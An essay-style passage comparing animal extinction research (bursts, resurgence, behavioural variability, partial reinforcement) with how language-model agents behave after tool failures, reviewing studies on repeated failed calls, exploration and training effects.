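An unwanted behaviour can also return when the behaviour that replaced it is rewarded less often, which psychologists call resurgence. In *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, Briggs, Fisher and colleagues (2018) studied treatments in which therapists rewarded a more acceptable request, then gradually made that reward less frequent. The old destructive behaviour came back in 19 of 25 cases (76%), sometimes above its average level before treatment. On a graph of the old behaviour alone, resurgence could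 look like a late extinction burst, because the graph would not show the change in reward for the request.

Bursts have not looked more dependable in laboratory experiments, which allow more control. Katz took six pigeons through at least five cycles of reward and extinction. Each cycle had five sessions in which responding earned food, followed by eight in which it did not. Over whole sessions he found no bursts, though Katz and Lattal's 2020 article reports a single increase. Bursts sometimes appeared when he looked only at the first minute, most often in the first extinction session of a cycle. But the same bird could show a burst in one cycle and none in another.

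Lattal, Kuroda and Cook (2020) studied extinction after intermittent reinforcement. Increases in responding were rare and unsystematic, both in the first 20 minutes of a session of more than five hours and in a first session of 30 minutes. Measuring over periods that long could easily miss a burst that lasts a minute. Ferster and Skinner never mention bursts in the large collection of extinction records they published in 1957, and Katz suspects that brief bursts could have been missed there too. Their graphs show cumulative responses over several hours, so a brief change in slope at the start would be hard to see.

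It is also uncertain whether bursts depend on continuous reinforcement, as Anselme and Güntürkün propose. Katz notes that most experiments that reported bursts used continuous reinforcement, but that nobody had compared the schedules systematically. When Katz and Lattal compared them, bursts were no more likely after continuous reinforcement than after a schedule that required an average of five responses for each reward. The comparison used only six birds and produced few bursts, so it doesn't settle the question. In *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts*, Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2023) call estimates of the prevalence of bursts "highly disparate".

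### How measurement creates and hides bursts

Part of the disagreement comes from the length of time over which responses are averaged. Suppose a pigeon pecks 20 times a minute while it earns food. After the food stops, it pecks 50 times in the first minute, then 30, 20, 10 and 0, and doesn't peck again. Over a five-minute session, the average is 22 pecks a minute, a slight burst. Over a 15-minute session, the average is about 7, which hides the burst. Katz makes this argument about session length in general terms, and it explains why he found bursts only when he counted the first minute separately.

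Time spent eating also affects the measured response rate. Nist and Shahan (2021) examined how the measured prevalence of bursts depends on the time animals spend with the reinforcer and on the length of the intervals in which researchers count responses. Suppose a rat earns a pellet with every press, and takes two seconds to press and four seconds to fetch and eat the pellet. It presses ten times a minute. When the food stops, it no longer breaks off to eat, so it presses 30 times a minute. Its response rate has tripled, although each press still takes two seconds.

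A researcher who excludes eating time when calculating the press rate gets 30 presses a minute both before and after reward stops, and reports no burst. Another who includes eating time reports a large burst. It makes sense to exclude eating time when studying how vigorously the rat presses, but it should be included when studying how the rat divides its day.

Presses can become harder without becoming more frequent, but measurements of force can also mislead. In Holton's (1961) experiment, children pressed a window to earn tokens, and the recorded force was significantly higher on the first four trials without tokens than on the last four with them. Alessandri and Lattal (2025), in *Response-force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, point out that while tokens were available, the apparatus stopped recording force once a press reached the level needed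 for reward, but during extinction it recorded the whole press. The children may therefore have pressed just as hard while they were still earning tokens.

In their own experiment, Alessandri and Lattal continuously recorded how hard 15 students pressed a sensor with the left thumb to earn points worth one cent each. The students earned points only when their force fell within a set range. For five students the range stayed low, for five it stayed high, and for five it started high and came down in steps. Then the points stopped for five minutes.

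Whether force rose in extinction depended on the measure and the comparison. When Alessandri and Lattal compared peak force in extinction with the highest peak in nearly all of training, only five of the 15 students exceeded it. When they compared the first minute of extinction with the last minute of training, peaks were generally higher in extinction. Average force rose during the first minute in three of the five students whose range had come down, stayed level in one and fell in one. It rose in four of the five who had always had the low range.

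Alessandri and Lattal conclude that there was no systematic burst, and suggest that the high peaks may reflect variability, which increased when the points stopped. A more variable series has higher peaks even if its average stays the same. Some students had also pressed hard at the start of every session after a break, with or without extinction, and the extinction phase began after a break. Anyone who takes the maximum over a short stretch of an agent's log and calls it a burst will face the same objections.

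### The end of eating

Timothy Shahan, one of the psychologists who wrote the review with Fisher, has turned the effect of eating into a quantitative theory. It builds on the matching law, according to which animals divide their behaviour among activities in proportion to what those activities are worth. A simplified form is

B = k · V / (V + Vᵣ + Vₒ),

where B is the rate of responding, k is the highest possible rate, V is the value of responding, Vᵣ is the value of activities that come with the reward, such as collecting and eating it, and Vₒ is the value of everything else. While rewards keep coming, Shahan assumes that Vᵣ equals V.

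Suppose that both are 1 and that Vₒ is 0.2. These numbers are only for illustration. The share of behaviour that goes to the response is then:

- before extinction, 1/(1 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.45;
- just after it begins, when there is nothing left to eat, 1/(1 + 0.2) = 0.83;
- later, when V has fallen to 0.1, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.33.

The response nearly doubles because a competing activity has disappeared, then falls below its original level because the animal lowers its estimate of the response's value once reward has stopped. The calculation produces this pattern without making the animal more energetic.

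That estimate is a weighted average of past reward rates, in which recent minutes count for more:

V = Σ wₜRₜ, with wₜ = (1/t) / Σ(1/i).

Here Rₜ is the reward rate t minutes ago, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the remembered minutes, so the weights add to 1. If reward stops after an hour at a steady rate of 1, V falls to 0.79 after one minute, 0.52 after five, and 0.28 after twenty.

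The simplified version makes the burst last too long. If Vₒ stays at 0.2, the response's share stays above its original level until V falls below about 0.17, which takes over 40 minutes. If other activities become more attractive as V shrinks, so that Vₒ is 0.2/V, the burst ends in just under ten minutes. The predicted length of the burst therefore depends as much on the animal's other options as on how quickly it learns that the reward has stopped.

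The theory explains why an alternative reward can eliminate the burst. If eating disappears but another activity worth 1 takes its place, the response's share of behavior is still 1/(1 + 1 + 0.2) = 0.45, so responding does not increase.

The basic theory also predicts larger bursts after larger rewards. In a 2025 experiment by Shahan and colleagues (abstract reproduced on the Behaviorist Book Club page), rats earned either one pellet or six for responding. With six pellets, they responded less often during training, but their response rate rose more in the first minute without food. The basic theory did not predict that rats that had already been through extinction after one pellet would show a smaller burst when they later lost six. To account for this, the researchers had to add a process by which the rats learn to recognise that the food has stopped.

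Shahan's account, which is about time, explains less about force. An animal that no longer stops to eat has time for more presses, but this doesn't explain why it would press harder. In Alessandri and Lattal's experiment, the students' points appeared on a counter, so they didn't have to stop pressing to collect them. On Shahan's account, they had little competing activity to lose, which fits the absence of a systematic burst.

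### Frustration, surprise and learned effort

The older explanation, as in Amsel's theory of frustration, is that missing an expected reward energises the animal. Skinner, however, thought that a frustrated pigeon's cooing, wing-flapping and moving about the cage compete with pecking and help to explain why pecking declines. If frustration can account for both a rise and a fall in responding, the theory can't predict which will happen unless it specifies when frustration energises the response and when it interferes with it.

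Yamada, Matsui and Toda (2022), in *Extinction burst could be explained by curiosity-driven reinforcement learning*, propose a different addition, curiosity. In their model, an animal is drawn both to reward and to actions whose results it expects to be surprising. They define curiosity as an expected reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it predicted. When a reliable reward disappears, these errors suddenly become large, so the animal becomes more curious about the action that used to produce it.

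A simplified version of the published model shows how this can produce a burst when the plain value rule could not. As before, the value V starts at 1 and falls by a fifth with each omitted reward. A curiosity term C starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the size of the latest error on each trial. The strength of the response is V + C.

| Omitted rewards | V | C | V + C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
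| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The response rises by 30%, then returns to its old strength by the fourth omission. It rises only because curiosity (C) grows faster than value falls. If C moved only a tenth of the way on each trial, the first omission would add 0.1 to the response through curiosity and subtract 0.2 through lost value, so there would be no burst.

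The same toy model predicts no burst after unreliable reward. An animal that is rewarded half the time has a V of about 0.5 and is already wrong by about 0.5 on every trial, so C is about 0.5 too. When the rewards stop, the first error is no larger than usual, and V falls. Anselme and Güntürkün's view is broadly similar. They suggest that the extra effort lets an animal find out quickly whether a task still brings reward.

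In all these accounts, the loss of reward produces the burst by itself. *Shaping the extinction burst* (2026) reports evidence that animals learn it. Twenty rats earned three pellets for each response and went through extinction several times. The rats kept bursting in later extinctions if a burst was followed by renewed access to food, but otherwise their bursts gradually disappeared. After their bursts had gone unrewarded, the rats also did not burst when a new kind of response stopped earning food.

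The same lesson could come from ordinary life, where a stuck door often opens if you push harder and a parent may give in to a louder demand. A rat that bursts on its first day of extinction might be applying something it learned outside the laboratory. The experiment shows that reward can maintain a burst, but it doesn't show where the first one came from.

Alessandri and Lattal found that training can also teach the reverse, easing off when reward stops. The students whose required force came down in steps had repeatedly stopped earning points at their usual force and then earned them again by pressing more softly. When the points stopped for good, these students made more weak presses in the first minute than those who had trained at a constant force.

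### Which of these causes could an agent have?

A language model doesn't eat, so losing reward doesn't free up time it would have spent eating. Something like Shahan's competition can still occur, because success gives an agent other work to do. When its tests pass, a coding agent updates the documentation, starts on the next request or writes a summary. When they fail, it does none of this, and a larger share of its commands goes to editing and testing. The models in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* were more likely to call a tool after a failed call than after a successful one. The whole difference could arise without a burst, because a model that has just received the result it needed has less reason to call the tool again.

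Frustration and curiosity both require a record of past rewards. Group relative training keeps no such record, but a deployed agent could still form an expectation from its context. A model will usually assign a lower probability to a failure message after twenty passing tests than after twenty failing ones, so the message is measurably more surprising. It is not known whether this surprise makes the agent work harder, and a model can predict an event badly without investigating it further.

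Learned effort is the most plausible candidate, because training can reward whatever an agent does after an error, much as renewed food rewarded the rats' bursts. If so, an agent's response to failure should depend on its training. A developer who penalises long attempts could produce an agent that eases off after failure, an effect Alessandri and Lattal produced in their students.

If an agent has learned to try harder in response to failure messages, it should do so whether it had succeeded twenty times before the error or never. This differs from a true extinction burst, like the textbook rat's, which depends on earlier success.

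Hunger affects how animals and people behave in extinction, but an agent has no counterpart to it. In *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated*, Lambert, Hayward and colleagues (2026) had 90 adults with disabilities perform a simple action, usually picking up a die and dropping it, for a snack or a favourite sound. People who had been willing to do more work for the reward persisted more when it stopped, although the relation was hard to see in individual graphs. In an earlier analysis of 69 of these people, those who had received just one reward before extinction were more likely to persist than those who had received almost as much as they wanted.

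### Failed runs are longer anyway

The most obvious evidence that agents work harder is the length of their failed runs. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of several coding agents on real software problems and found that the failed ones were consistently longer and more variable. A user who watches an agent produce pages of edits without fixing the bug may well conclude that it is trying harder.

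Failed runs can be longer than successful ones even if the agent doesn't put more effort into each attempt, because a run ends when the agent succeeds. Suppose an agent puts the same effort into every attempt at a task, has a 20% chance of solving it each time, and stops when it succeeds or after ten attempts. Its successful runs will last 3.8 attempts on average, and every failed run will last ten, more than two and a half times as long.

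Holton's measurements had much the same fault. The apparatus stopped recording each press when it reached the level needed for reward, so rewarded presses looked weaker than unrewarded ones. Similarly, an agent's log stops recording a run when the agent succeeds.

Comparing later attempts with earlier ones can still mislead if the tasks differ in difficulty, because the easier tasks get solved and drop out. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50% chance of success and 1,000 tokens per attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance and 3,000 tokens. The average first attempt takes 2,000 tokens. By the fourth, most of the easy tasks have been solved, and the average is about 2,700. A graph of effort against the number of failures would rise steadily, even though effort stayed constant within each run. Tracking effort on the same task within a single run avoids this problem, as does using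 impossible tasks, which never drop out of the sample.

Token counts are also confusing because software often reports the text a model reads together with the text it writes. An agent rereads its whole context at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the agent reads about ten times as much at the tenth step as at the first, and the bill rises even if it writes only one short command each time. Only the newly written text is a reasonable measure of effort, and even that can include long passages copied from earlier attempts.

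Training itself can lengthen wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the original form of group relative policy optimisation divides the update for each response by the response's length. A failed attempt with an advantage of −0.38 gets a penalty of −0.00038 per token if it has 1,000 tokens, and a tenth of that if it has 10,000. Long wrong answers therefore get the mildest correction per token, and the model drifts towards longer wrong answers. Among right answers, short ones get the strongest encouragement per token. A gap in length between failed and successful answers can therefore come from this division in the training formula. *DAPO* removes this bias by averaging over all the tokens in a batch, and its length penalty discourages very long responses.

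### When reasoning got shorter on harder puzzles

One well-known result seemed to show the opposite of a burst. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. They reported that the models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, up to roughly the size at which their accuracy collapsed. Beyond that point the models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Many readers took this as a sign that the models were giving up.

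In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so models had been marked wrong for not solving them. Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured how much a model could write out. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. When asked for a short program that would generate the moves, models could answer for large towers.

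*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later replication, supported part of each side. It found that models solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers when given only solvable versions. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through the moves in stages, so limits on how much they could write don't fully explain the failures.

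The models in these studies are now several generations old, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The shape of the curve is still interesting, but it has little to do with extinction, which requires that something that used to work stops working. Shojaee and colleagues varied the difficulty of the puzzles. Each puzzle was a fresh question, and the model received no message that an earlier answer had failed.

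### What would count as a burst in an agent

In a burst, an agent's effort would rise above its level during success soon after failures begin, then decline as they continue. Total run length can't show any part of this pattern, and neither can the number of submissions in the impossible coding tasks of Zhong and colleagues, which was capped. A researcher could still count how much the agents wrote, or how many commands they issued, between submissions. But those agents started on a task they had never solved, so there was no earlier period of success to compare these counts with.

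A better test would give the agent a long series of similar jobs, such as converting 60 files with the same tool. The tool would work for the first 30 files and return an error for the rest. The baseline would be the agent's behavior before the change, normally one call per file. The researcher would count calls per file and newly written tokens per call, and would separate repeated calls from attempts to diagnose the fault. Repeated calls resemble a rat pressing the lever ten times in quick succession, which is a burst, whereas reading the tool's manual is more like pressing once and then inspecting the food magazine.

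The experiment would need two sets of comparison runs. In one, the tool works throughout, which shows whether the agent's output grows anyway as its context gets longer. In the other, the tool never works. If the agent makes as many calls in these runs as it does when the tool fails after 30 successes, the error message is probably triggering a learned routine, or the agent keeps calling because it can't finish a file and move on. If it makes many more calls after the successes, the loss itself matters, and frustration or curiosity becomes a more plausible explanation.

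The experiment can show a decline in effort only if the agent is also free to slow down. The agent needs something else to do, such as moving on to other files or reporting the fault, and a turn limit it is unlikely to reach. Otherwise the run may end while effort is still rising, and we won't know whether it would have fallen.

A single run would not be enough to show a burst. If a researcher compared the first three failed files with the last five successful ones and counted any new maximum as a burst, chance alone would again produce one in up to 37.5% of runs. To avoid this, the researcher could save the context just before the tool breaks, restart the agent from it many times with the tool working and many times with it broken, and compare the averages.

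## Does failure make behaviour more varied or more repetitive?

Rats, pigeons and mice tend to vary their behaviour more early in extinction, when an action has stopped earning a reward, although their old habits mostly survive. Small language models, by contrast, often become more likely to write a failed command again once it is in their context. Larger models also get stuck, often by settling on one approach too early, but it is less clear that failure is the cause.

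### More variety, same favourites

Antonitis (1951) rewarded rats with food for poking their noses anywhere along a horizontal slot 50 centimetres long. With training, the rats settled on one or a few places, but when the food stopped, their pokes spread out again. *Elevated dopamine alters consummatory pattern generation and increases behavioral variability during learning* reports a similar result in mice that lick a spout for sugar water. When the sugar stopped, the duration of their licks became more variable, which the paper interprets as exploration.

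Neuringer, Kornell and Olufs (2001) studied sequences of actions in rats that could press two levers and a key. One group earned food only for a fixed sequence (left lever, key, right lever). A second earned it for varying the sequence, and a third got food as often as the second, whatever sequence it produced. The researchers then withheld food for four sessions. All three groups responded less and less, but their most common sequences stayed the most common, while the rarest ones became somewhat more frequent.

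Language models have a setting with much the same effect, called temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its choices when it picks the next token. If a model chooses between three one-token commands with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, doubling the temperature changes these to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The order stays the same, and the rarest command gains the most in proportion. But developers set the temperature and ordinarily keep it fixed for the whole run. Failure could therefore make an agent's behaviour more varied in the way it does a rat's only if the record of failures in the context also flattened the probabilities.

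The human evidence is mixed. Kinloch, Foster and McEwan (2009), in *Extinction-Induced Variability in Human Behavior*, found only two earlier experiments with people, with conflicting results. In one of them (Maes, 2003), people's key sequences became less varied when the word "correct" stopped appearing. In the first experiment by Kinloch and colleagues, 11 adults earned points by pressing a space bar, only if they waited long enough between presses. When the points stopped, the gaps between presses became more variable for all 11. Slowing down could explain part of this, since two of them left gaps of more than 200 seconds, but it doesn't explain why everyone's shortest gap also became shorter.

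In their second experiment, people drew rectangles with a mouse and again earned points for waiting. The timing became more variable in extinction, but the size of the rectangles, which had never affected the points, did not. Antonitis's rats, by contrast, varied the position of their pokes even though position had never mattered.

### The return of an old response

Variation helps an animal because a reward can only strengthen something the animal does. Nergaard and Holth (2020) point out in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* that without new variation, selection can only narrow behaviour further. If food moves to a place that a rat tries on 1% of its pokes, the rat will need about 100 pokes on average to find it. If extinction raises that share to 5%, the rat will need about 20.

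An animal can also show resurgence, going back to something that worked before. *Extinction Induced Resurgence* (Epstein, 1985) describes six pigeons that had earned food by pecking one of two keys. The experimenter stopped the food for at least one hour-long session, then rewarded a different action, such as turning or raising a wing, 20 times. When this action also stopped earning food, it declined over 21 to 195 seconds. Every bird then began pecking the old key again at a fairly high rate.

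*A Comprehensive Systematic Review of Procedures and Analyses* (Podlesnik, Ritchey and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers use resurgence to study both relapse after treatment and flexibility in problem-solving. Returning to an old method is a relapse if a therapist wanted to get rid of it, but it is sensible if the newer method has failed and the old one might work again.

Clinical counts of resurgence have the same weakness as the counts of extinction bursts. Briggs and colleagues counted a return of destructive behaviour at 47 (42%) of the 111 steps at which therapists made the reward for an acceptable request scarcer, but they used Lerman and Iwata's rule, which ordinary day-to-day variation can satisfy by chance. Epstein's pigeons are better evidence, because all six went back to a response that had gone through extinction.

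A coding agent may also go back to its first fix after its second one fails. This would count as resurgence only if the first fix had once worked. If the agent goes back just as readily to a fix that never worked, copying from the context is a simpler explanation.

### Small models repeat what they have just seen fail

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether a record of a failed action makes a model less likely to repeat it. The six models were tiny by current standards, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The main tests used a simulated office with twelve tools, such as one for looking up a contact. Each model saw a goal, any steps that had already succeeded, and a failed tool call with its error message. Gumaan made the failed calls by slightly altering correct ones, for instance by leaving out an argument, so every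 model was shown the same mistakes.

The main measure is the corrective gain,

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o),

where a is the failed call, o is the error message, C is the context before the attempt, and π gives the model's probability of writing the call. A positive gain means that the record of failure made a repeat less likely, as the designer of an agent would hope. The gain was negative for all six models, with an average of −17.38.

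A change of that size multiplies the probability by about 35 million. The multiplier can be this large because any exact string of a dozen or more tokens starts with a tiny probability. Gumaan therefore also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the probability among these four calls rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

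Gumaan also checked what the models would write under greedy decoding, in which a model always takes its most probable next token. After seeing a call fail, they would have reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before seeing the failure. The two smallest models would have repeated the call in more than 40% of cases. Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never would have, although the call became more probable for them too.

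The record of a failed call contains both the call and the error message. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement of the call. The call's wording accounted for 83% of the record's effect on the chance of a repeat. On tool calls, the error message slightly increased that chance, perhaps because it named the same tool and argument again. Replacing the error with a false report of success changed the log-probability of a repeat by less than 1 in five of the six models, whereas the whole record changed it by 12 to 24.

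The models were about as likely to repeat a call that had apparently failed as one that had apparently worked, so within the context these calls barely count as operant responses.

Gumaan argues that the models can read error messages, but that their tendency to copy affects their output more than the messages do. Tests on repairing short Python programs give this some support, because the error output made the models slightly less likely to repeat the failed program. The results on tool calls can be explained equally well by the models hardly using the message.

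### How copying keeps a failed command alive

Induction heads are a known mechanism for copying from the context. These attention heads match the latest text to an earlier passage and make whatever followed that passage more probable. Once an agent has written a tool's name, an induction head can match it to the failed call that began the same way and favour that call's next token. The match gets closer as the agent copies more of the call. Gumaan measured probabilities and didn't examine the heads, so this explanation is an inference, but a control supports it. The tested call was much less probable when the context recorded the failure of a different wrong call than when it recorded the tested call's own failure.

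Each additional identical failure in the context made another repeat more likely, although the effect was levelling off. The second failure raised the log-probability of a repeat by a further 3.33, and the third raised it by about 0.70 more.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks for up to six steps each. It solved 42% of them. It also showed perseveration, which means repeating an action after it has stopped working. Of its failed actions, 31% exactly repeated an earlier failure in the same run, and in one run it sent the same faulty command to save a file five times in a row.

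The free runs also complicate the main result. When Gumaan deleted each failed step from the transcript, exact repeats rose to 80%, because a model that always takes its most probable option does the same thing again in the same context. So when this model had chosen the call itself, it repeated the call less if the failure stayed in the transcript. The main tests used calls that the models would not have written on their own. Those calls start with a low probability, so it can rise a lot but fall only a little.

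The effect also seems to weaken as models get larger. In SmolLM2, the only family that Gumaan tested at several sizes, the gain went from −23.92 at 135 million parameters to −18.62 at 360 million and −13.91 at 1.7 billion. A line through all six models reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out any one model moves that point to somewhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on the estimate. Kwon and colleagues measured copying in a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, which suggests that the problem persists at that size. Neither study tested models of the size that companies now sell for coding.

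How much looping a study finds also depends on how it defines looping. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) counts a run as looping if the agent takes the same action at least five times in a row, or if one action makes up at least half of all its steps. For a simulated web shop, it lowers the threshold to three identical searches. An agent that cycles through three useless commands, each making up a third of its steps, would not count as looping under the first definition. Some repetition is also sensible, since a request to a busy server may succeed the second time.

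### Backup plans and early commitment

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether larger models look for another route. It gave agents 830 questions and a library of 4,450 functions for querying databases. Each question had at least two solutions that used different functions. The software could disable the first function an agent called and return an error, but another solution always remained. The agent was then in much the same position as a pigeon whose key has stopped working while another key still delivers food.

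Every model that Wang and colleagues tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did worse when functions failed in this way. The agents often didn't try another route, even when the researchers restricted the choice of functions. Larger models answered more questions overall but still lost accuracy. When the researchers disabled every solution, some models kept going until they ran out of turns. All these models are now well behind the best ones. The study also used greedy decoding, which removes random variation that might have led an agent to another function. The agents had no history of success with the disabled function, so the experiment tests flexibility after an error, not extinction.

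Agents can also fail to explore when nothing has gone wrong. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), models searched a landscape for its highest point using a limited number of measurements. They often settled on a nearby peak early and used most of their remaining measurements around it. Simple programs that searched widely first and then focused on the best area did better.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) found the same habit in agents that delegated work to one of two other agents over 50 rounds. They chose one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many of the 30 runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that gives extra weight to options it has tried less usually ended up choosing the better agent.

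These errors have more in common with the behaviour of Antonitis's rats while food was still available than with the perseveration they resemble. A low peak or a mediocre partner still brings some reward, so the agent accepts it and stops looking, much as the rats settled on one part of the slot.

An agent may also repeat itself because it has trouble coming up with new things to try. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a budget of simulated laboratory measurements. A high reading could reflect a good candidate or random error, so it made sense to repeat some measurements, but three of the models spent most of their budget on re-testing. When given a list of untried candidates, these three re-tested less, and two of them made much better final choices on real protein data. They could explore, but they had trouble coming up with new candidates. One of the five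 models made the opposite mistake on an artificial landscape, trusting single readings too much.

More recent models can fail by stopping their search too early. Agents in *You Know What I Mean* (2026) had to find the item that someone in a conversation was referring to. For the stronger models, 70–92% of failures happened before the agent had come across the right item. Once an agent had found it, it chose correctly 87–91% of the time. Several agents found little more after their first few tool calls. Gemini-3-Flash searched more widely and did better overall, while Claude Code with Opus 4.7 used fewer calls and was slightly less accurate. Stopping early narrows the search, but these agents weren't repeating a failed command, so the results don't show whether the copying that Gumaan measured also affects models of this size.

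### What training does to variety

All the results so far concern models whose weights stay fixed while they work. Training could change how varied they are in the first place. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated the two halves of the usual training signal on mathematics problems. One version of the training only made correct answers more probable. The other only made wrong answers less probable. (In animal psychology, "negative reinforcement" means strengthening a response by removing something unpleasant, such as a shock. Making a wrong answer less probable is closer to punishment.)

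Training the model only on its correct answers improved its performance on a single attempt but worsened it with many attempts per problem, because its answers became less diverse. Training only by penalising wrong answers improved performance at every number of attempts up to 256, and often matched or beat standard methods that also reward correct answers. Lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of other answers, mostly those the model was already fairly likely to give.

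Penalties don't always increase variety. Suppose a model chooses among three approaches with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Training then penalises one failed attempt, using the policy-gradient rule with a step size of 1 and an advantage of −1.

| Approach that failed | Probabilities after the update |
|---|---|
| The favourite (0.6) | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 |
| The rarest (0.1) | 0.71, 0.26, 0.03 |

Penalising a model's most likely approach when it fails makes its behaviour more varied, while penalising its least likely approach makes its behaviour less varied. The benefit that Zhu, Xia and colleagues found therefore depends on which answers tend to be wrong. If the model's favourite answer is usually wrong, penalties make other answers more likely. On a task where every approach fails, the two effects cancel on average, as they did between retrying and switching.

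Experimenters can make the behaviour of pigeons and rats highly variable by rewarding only sequences of responses that differ from recent ones. Some psychologists conclude that variability itself can be reinforced. Nergaard and Holth prefer the simpler explanation that the procedure keeps weakening whichever sequences are currently common and strengthening the rare ones, so the animal's behaviour becomes varied even though it hasn't learned to vary. Penalties for frequent wrong answers could have the same effect on a language model.

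Rewarding only success can leave an agent poorly prepared for change. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text-based simulation and then altered the environment. Agents trained only to complete the task did substantially worse after the change. Performance fell much less for agents that were also trained to explore. The paper attributes this to the agents checking the state of the environment and trying other strategies after negative feedback. *Learning to Explore* (2026) trains agents to recognise when exploration is worthwhile. One of its models, with 2 billion parameters, did better than much larger ones.

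Rats can learn this too. Hopson, Burt and Neuringer (2002) alternated periods in which rats got food for varying their lever presses with periods in which they got it for repeating one sequence. No light or sound marked the change, so the rats could detect it only from whether their presses produced food. Their presses became more varied after a switch to rewarding variation and more repetitive after a switch to rewarding repetition. If missing food automatically made rats vary, their presses should have become more varied after both switches. An agent with the right training might likewise respond to an error by trying something new, because that has worked before.

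### Noise or search?

When an agent does change its approach after a failure, it may simply have become less predictable, like the rats whose rare sequences became more common. Or it may be doing planned search, using the error message to choose a better alternative.

The evidence favours search, though no study here tests the question directly. A deployed agent's temperature doesn't rise when it fails, and Gumaan's results show that a failure in the context can make a small model's choices less varied. Models are also good at proposing sensible alternatives, which a rat whose lever stops working has no comparable way to do. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) found that models help to explore large sets of options by suggesting suitable candidates when the options have meanings.

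Counting how many different things an agent tries won't distinguish search from noise, since both increase variety. A better measure is how much the agent's next strategy depends on the error message. In information theory, this is

I = H(A) − H(A | M),

where H(A) is the entropy of the next strategy, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and H(A | M) is the entropy that remains once we know the message. Suppose there are four equally common error messages and four possible strategies. An agent that picks a strategy at random has an H(A) of 2 bits, and knowing the message doesn't help to predict its choice, so I is 0. An agent that matches each message to the right strategy also has an H(A) of 2 bits, but its choice is fully predictable from the message, so I is 2. Both agents are equally varied, but only the second is using the feedback.

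To measure this, a researcher could save the context just after a failure, insert error messages that point to different causes, and sample 100 next actions for each. The researcher should compare strategies rather than exact strings, because the same strategy can produce different strings. In one run, after software stopped Gumaan's model from repeating a failed call exactly, the model kept making the same call with pieces of the error message added. The researcher should also shuffle the messages among the samples and recalculate I, because small samples inflate it. The agent's actions could still depend strongly on familiar messages because of a routine learned in training, so some of the messages should describe faults the agent is unlikely to have met before.

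Many agents see only that the tests failed, not why. If such an agent were planning its search, it would tend not to repeat approaches that had already failed. *Arbor* (2026), a study of agents that speed up computer systems, measures coverage, which is the share of a fixed list of strategies that an agent tries at least once. With ten equally attractive strategies, an agent choosing at random would try about 6.5 different ones in ten attempts, while an agent that never repeated a failed strategy would try all ten.

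Removing the record of earlier attempts should then reduce the second agent's coverage but not the first's, if both choose with some randomness. Neuringer (1991) ran a similar test on rats by forcing them to pause between presses. Rats that had to repeat a fixed sequence made many more mistakes when the pauses exceeded six seconds, presumably because they forgot what they had just done. Rats that earned food for varying their sequences did as well as before or better, so their variety didn't seem to depend on remembering what they had already tried.

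## Does a history of occasional reward make animals and agents persist longer?

A history of occasional reward usually does make animals persist longer. A rat that found food on only some of its runs down an alley keeps running longer after the food stops than a rat that found food every time. This is called the partial reinforcement extinction effect. It seems odd at first, because we would expect an action that was always rewarded to become the stronger habit.

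No published experiment seems to have varied how often language-model agents succeed in training and then counted their attempts at an impossible task. The indirect evidence is mixed, and much of it depends on whether agents are rewarded for quitting.

### What the animal experiments found

*Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* credits the effect to the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys, who reported it in 1939. Humphreys taught people to blink at a light by following it with a puff of air to the eye. Some people got the puff on every trial, and others on a random half of the trials. When the puffs stopped, those who had received them half the time kept blinking for longer.

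*Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)* describes a typical version of the experiment, which uses a runway. A rat waits in a start box for ten seconds until a door opens, then runs down an alley to a goal box. It makes two runs a day for ten days, on the schedule FF, FN, NN, FN, NF, NF, FF, NF, FN, NF, where F means food and N means nothing. Then the food stops altogether. To demonstrate the effect, an experimenter compares these rats with others that found food on all 20 runs.

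Anselme and Güntürkün call the effect robust and note that it appears even when both groups respond at the same rate before extinction. They also point out that most attempts fail in the wild. Spotted hyenas succeed in about 30% of their hunts and leopards in 14–38%. A leopard with a 14% success rate has a 22% chance of failing ten times in a row, so it would often starve if it stopped hunting after ten straight failures.

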